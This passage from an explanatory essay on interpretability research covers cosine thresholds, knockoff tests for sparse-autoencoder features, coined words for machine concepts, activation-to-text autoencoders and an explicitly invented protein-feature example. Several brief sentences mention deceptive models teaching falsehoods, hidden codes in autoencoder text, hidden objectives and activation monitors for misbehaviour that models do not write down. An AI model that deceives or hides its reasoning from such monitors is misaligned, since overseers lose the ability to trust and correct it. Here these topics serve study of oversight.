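Researchers disagree about whether separately trained models learn the same things. Pierucci and colleagues cite a comparison that found little evidence of overall convergence after correcting for model size, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours across models. They also point out that two models could share a distinction that people cannot describe.

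Similarity thresholds transfer badly as well. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the same cosine means different things in lists of different lengths:

| Length of the lists | Standard deviation of a random cosine | How far 0.7 is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 questions | 0.50 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 15 questions | 0.26 | 2.7 |
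| 43 questions | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| 768 activations | 0.036 | 19.4 |

With four questions, two random lists of loadings would reach a cosine of 0.7 about 9 per cent of the time, even before a Procrustes rotation improves the match. Loadings often share a sign, which makes chance agreement more likely. For example, two long lists of unrelated numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

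Learned features don't spread out evenly, but even if they occupied only 50 of the 768 dimensions, 0.7 would be about five standard deviations above zero. The match is therefore almost certainly more than luck.

A cosine threshold that rules out chance does not establish that two features are the same. In any number of dimensions, when two directions have a cosine of 0.7, only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other (0.7² = 0.49). This helps explain why the best cut-off for the directions in Li's image models was 0.96.

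### Decoy features and false discoveries

An SAE with tens of thousands of features creates the same multiple-testing problem as the factor zoo in finance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tackles it with knockoffs, which are decoy variables that imitate the features but cannot contain any extra information about the outcome. The method works like this:

1. Record how active each feature is on each text, along with a label for the text, such as positive or negative.
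2. Generate a decoy for every feature without looking at the labels. The decoys must have the same correlations as the real features, so that swapping any feature with its decoy would leave the overall statistical pattern unchanged.
3. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and decoys together.
4. For each feature j, subtract the size of the decoy's weight from the size of the feature's weight:

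W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

5. Find the smallest margin τ for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W_j ≥ τ) ≤ q

where q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. Keep the features with W_j of at least τ.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of features that score below their decoys by a given margin therefore estimates how many useless ones score above theirs by that margin. Suppose 60 features score above their decoys by at least 0.1 and 9 score below by as much. With one added to the lower-scoring count, the ratio is (9 + 1)/60, or 17 per cent, which exceeds a target of 10 per cent. If 40 score above by at least 0.2 and 3 score below by as much, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10 per cent, and the researcher can keep the 40.

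Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-70M. The labels came from 4,096 sentences in film reviews. Only the 512 most active features were tested, to keep the calculation manageable. At a target of 10 per cent, the method kept 129 of them.

A feature can fail this test and still be real, so the result does not justify Enkhbayar's description of the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for dates, for example, may be real but useless for judging a film review. A real sentiment feature can also fail, because the test measures what a feature adds to all the others, and a near-duplicate may already supply the same information.

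The 10 per cent guarantee also requires decoys that match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are exactly zero on many inputs, so the real error rate could be higher. Enkhbayar acknowledges that testing only the most active features may miss rare ones. An association with sentiment also doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

Knockoffs can test a feature that has no name or interpretation. They only require a target to predict, such as an enzyme's melting temperature or the model's own output. But a real feature will fail the test if it is irrelevant to the chosen target, so a researcher with no idea what a feature does may not know which target to choose.

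### New words and prediction tests

People still need a way to think about a feature that passes these tests. Hewitt and colleagues propose creating new words for machine concepts. The researcher adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. Using data on preferred responses, they created words for a certain answer length and for diversity, and putting these words in a prompt changed the model's answers as intended. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and people could learn about that concept from the answers the word produced.

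One reply to the objection that existing words are enough is that a long description is awkward to use. People with no word for "house" could still describe one, but they couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

A new word makes a concept easier to refer to, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that this is not the same as understanding it. Their three words also began with familiar ideas (length, diversity and goodness), so the experiments don't show that the method works for a concept with no human counterpart. If a feature appears in only one training run, giving it a name may make an artefact look established.

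Prediction is a better test of whether anyone has grasped a feature. Researchers could show people passages where a feature is active and passages where it isn't, without naming the feature, then ask them to sort new ones. If they do better than people who studied a different feature, they have learned something about the one they were shown, even if they can't say what, just as many people can recognise a regional accent without being able to describe it.

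*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests that a language model could act as the teacher. It describes a hypothetical chess tutor that introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles suited to the player and answers questions. Such lessons are hard to evaluate because they change with the player's answers, so no two players receive the same one. Giving every player the same final test on new positions would solve part of this problem. The approach also depends on a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could teach something false.

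Researchers can also use prediction to check a written description. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of individual units in a network in several ways, including detecting when a unit is active, simulating its activity and composing inputs for it. They also compared the units with random directions.

One unit that responded to Colorado also responded, in rare cases, to tornadoes. Someone who had learned only the Colorado response would do well on most new examples, so a good test needs to include rare cases. It should also require predictions of what happens when the feature is strengthened, because someone can know what activates a feature without knowing what it does.

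### The search for features that resist description

In their September 2026 proposal, Pierucci and colleagues treat finding a feature and interpreting it as separate tasks. Researchers can specify a feature by its location, its direction or the procedure that detects it, and study it for years without knowing what it represents. To find candidates for "xeno-representations", they would look for three things:

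- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

Researchers should compare each intervention with random changes of the same size and check that the model's text stays fluent. They should look for candidate features in one set of data and test them in another, using a procedure fixed beforehand. They can also map which other features are nearby.

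They describe a hypothetical feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Broken expectation" fits all three loosely, but the model might be using a more precise distinction.

This is a sensible way to study unnamed features, but an ordinary mixture could meet all three requirements. Suppose an SAE has merged a feature for rivers with one for tax law. The merged feature could recur and affect the output, and its description could change depending on which examples the describer saw. Researchers would need to sort the examples into groups, then check whether each group has a simple description and its own effect.

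The third requirement also depends on the skill of whoever writes the descriptions. A better language model, or a biologist from another specialty, might recognise the pattern. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

A deeper difficulty is that everything researchers learn about a candidate feature helps them understand it. If they know what activates it, which features resemble it and what happens when it changes, they may be able to predict it on new examples. They would then understand it by the standard of *Agentic Interpretability*, even without a word for it. A truly alien feature would have to stay unpredictable after all this work, but then it would be hard to distinguish from one that researchers had studied badly.

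### Tools that translate activations into text

Some new tools skip the list of features and describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

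1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in a description, then moved the model's activations accordingly, the model changed the rhyme it was planning about half the time.

Such tools can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B about hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. But a native language is a familiar concept, so this doesn't show that the tools can convey an unfamiliar one.

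The training makes that difficult because it keeps the descriptions close to ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the describing copy for drifting from that style. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Such garbled text might carry information about a feature with no name, but people couldn't read it.

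Readable text can hide a private code too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained similar pairs on artificial data with known answers and found that they consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. A description might therefore use a familiar word for an unfamiliar feature, and the reader could not tell.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. They add that researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour by other methods, but often lack such a check for hidden objectives,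 where they most need the tool. Researchers often lack an independent check for unnamed features too, and the need for the tool is just as great there.

False details are common enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training method kept the benefit and limited the increase in false details. For an unnamed feature, though, even an accurate theme may be only the human concept nearest to it.

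*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a tool better suited to single features. Its language model writes an explanation from an SAE feature's direction, without any text that activates the feature. Researchers can then test the explanation on examples that weren't used to produce it. But a model that has learned to write explanations in ordinary language will probably name a familiar concept even when none fits.

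In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave these methods a larger role. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable parts, aiming eventually to understand them fully. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

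The monitors look for misbehaviour that people can already name, so their success wouldn't show that the tools can convey unnamed features. Researchers could test this directly by comparing v·h with v·ĥ over thousands of inputs, where v is the direction of an unnamed feature. A correlation near zero would mean that the feature was not preserved, even if the overall score was 0.7. A high correlation would mean that the text carried the information, and researchers could then edit the text to find out which words carried it.

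### An invented protein feature

Suppose an SAE trained on a protein model has a feature, number 5,172, that matches nothing in any database. All the numbers here are invented:

| Test | Result for feature 5,172 |
|---|---|
| Noise baseline | It is one of 900 features, out of 10,000, whose activity clusters strongly in the folded protein. Only 12 of 10,000 do so when the model's weights are shuffled. |
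| Recurrence | 17 of 20 SAEs trained from other seeds have a match with a cosine above 0.7, and 9 have one above 0.96. |
| Known-case validation | The same procedure finds 38 of 100 withheld database concepts. |
| Out-of-sample prediction | In 200 new enzymes, those with the feature melt at temperatures 1.7°C higher on average, with a standard error of 0.5. |
| Intervention | Deleting it lowers the model's probability for the correct nearby amino acids by 0.06. Deleting any of 200 similarly active features lowers it by at most 0.03. |
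| Teachability | Biologists who study examples can pick which of two new amino acids activates it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who studied another feature. |
| Plausible explanation | Three automatic descriptions disagree, and the best is right 58 per cent of the time on the biologists' test. |

The noise baseline suggests that only about 12 of the 900 clustered features would have appeared without learning. The feature recurs in most runs, but fewer than half of the runs contain a match close enough to suggest the same effect. The intervention shows that the model uses the feature, and the biologists have learned something that the descriptions miss. The 38 withheld concepts are a reason to trust the procedure, but not evidence about this feature.

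The researchers chose 20 promising features using one set of enzymes, then tested all 20 on the new set, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The melting-temperature result passes, since a difference of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0007. But enzymes from heat-loving bacteria are often related, so the feature might just track ancestry. When the researchers compare only enzymes from the same family, the difference falls to 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, and the p-value of about 0.02 no longer passes.

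A laboratory experiment could separate the two explanations. The researchers take 30 enzymes, replace an amino acid where the feature is active, and measure the melting temperature. In another copy of each enzyme, they replace a similar amino acid where the feature is inactive. The first change lowers the melting temperature by 4.0°C on average and the second by 2.5°C, a difference of 1.5°C with a standard error of 0.5°C. Ancestry can't explain this difference, because the researchers made both changes to the same enzymes, so the feature seems to mark places that matter for stability.

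The descriptions might still disagree because the feature is a mixture. The researchers therefore sort the 30 enzymes into two equal groups by the local shape of the protein. The difference is 2.9°C in one group and 0.1°C in the other. Feature 5,172 probably combines two patterns, only one of which affects stability. The researchers could train a larger SAE to see whether it separates the two patterns, then repeat the tests on each before proposing a name.
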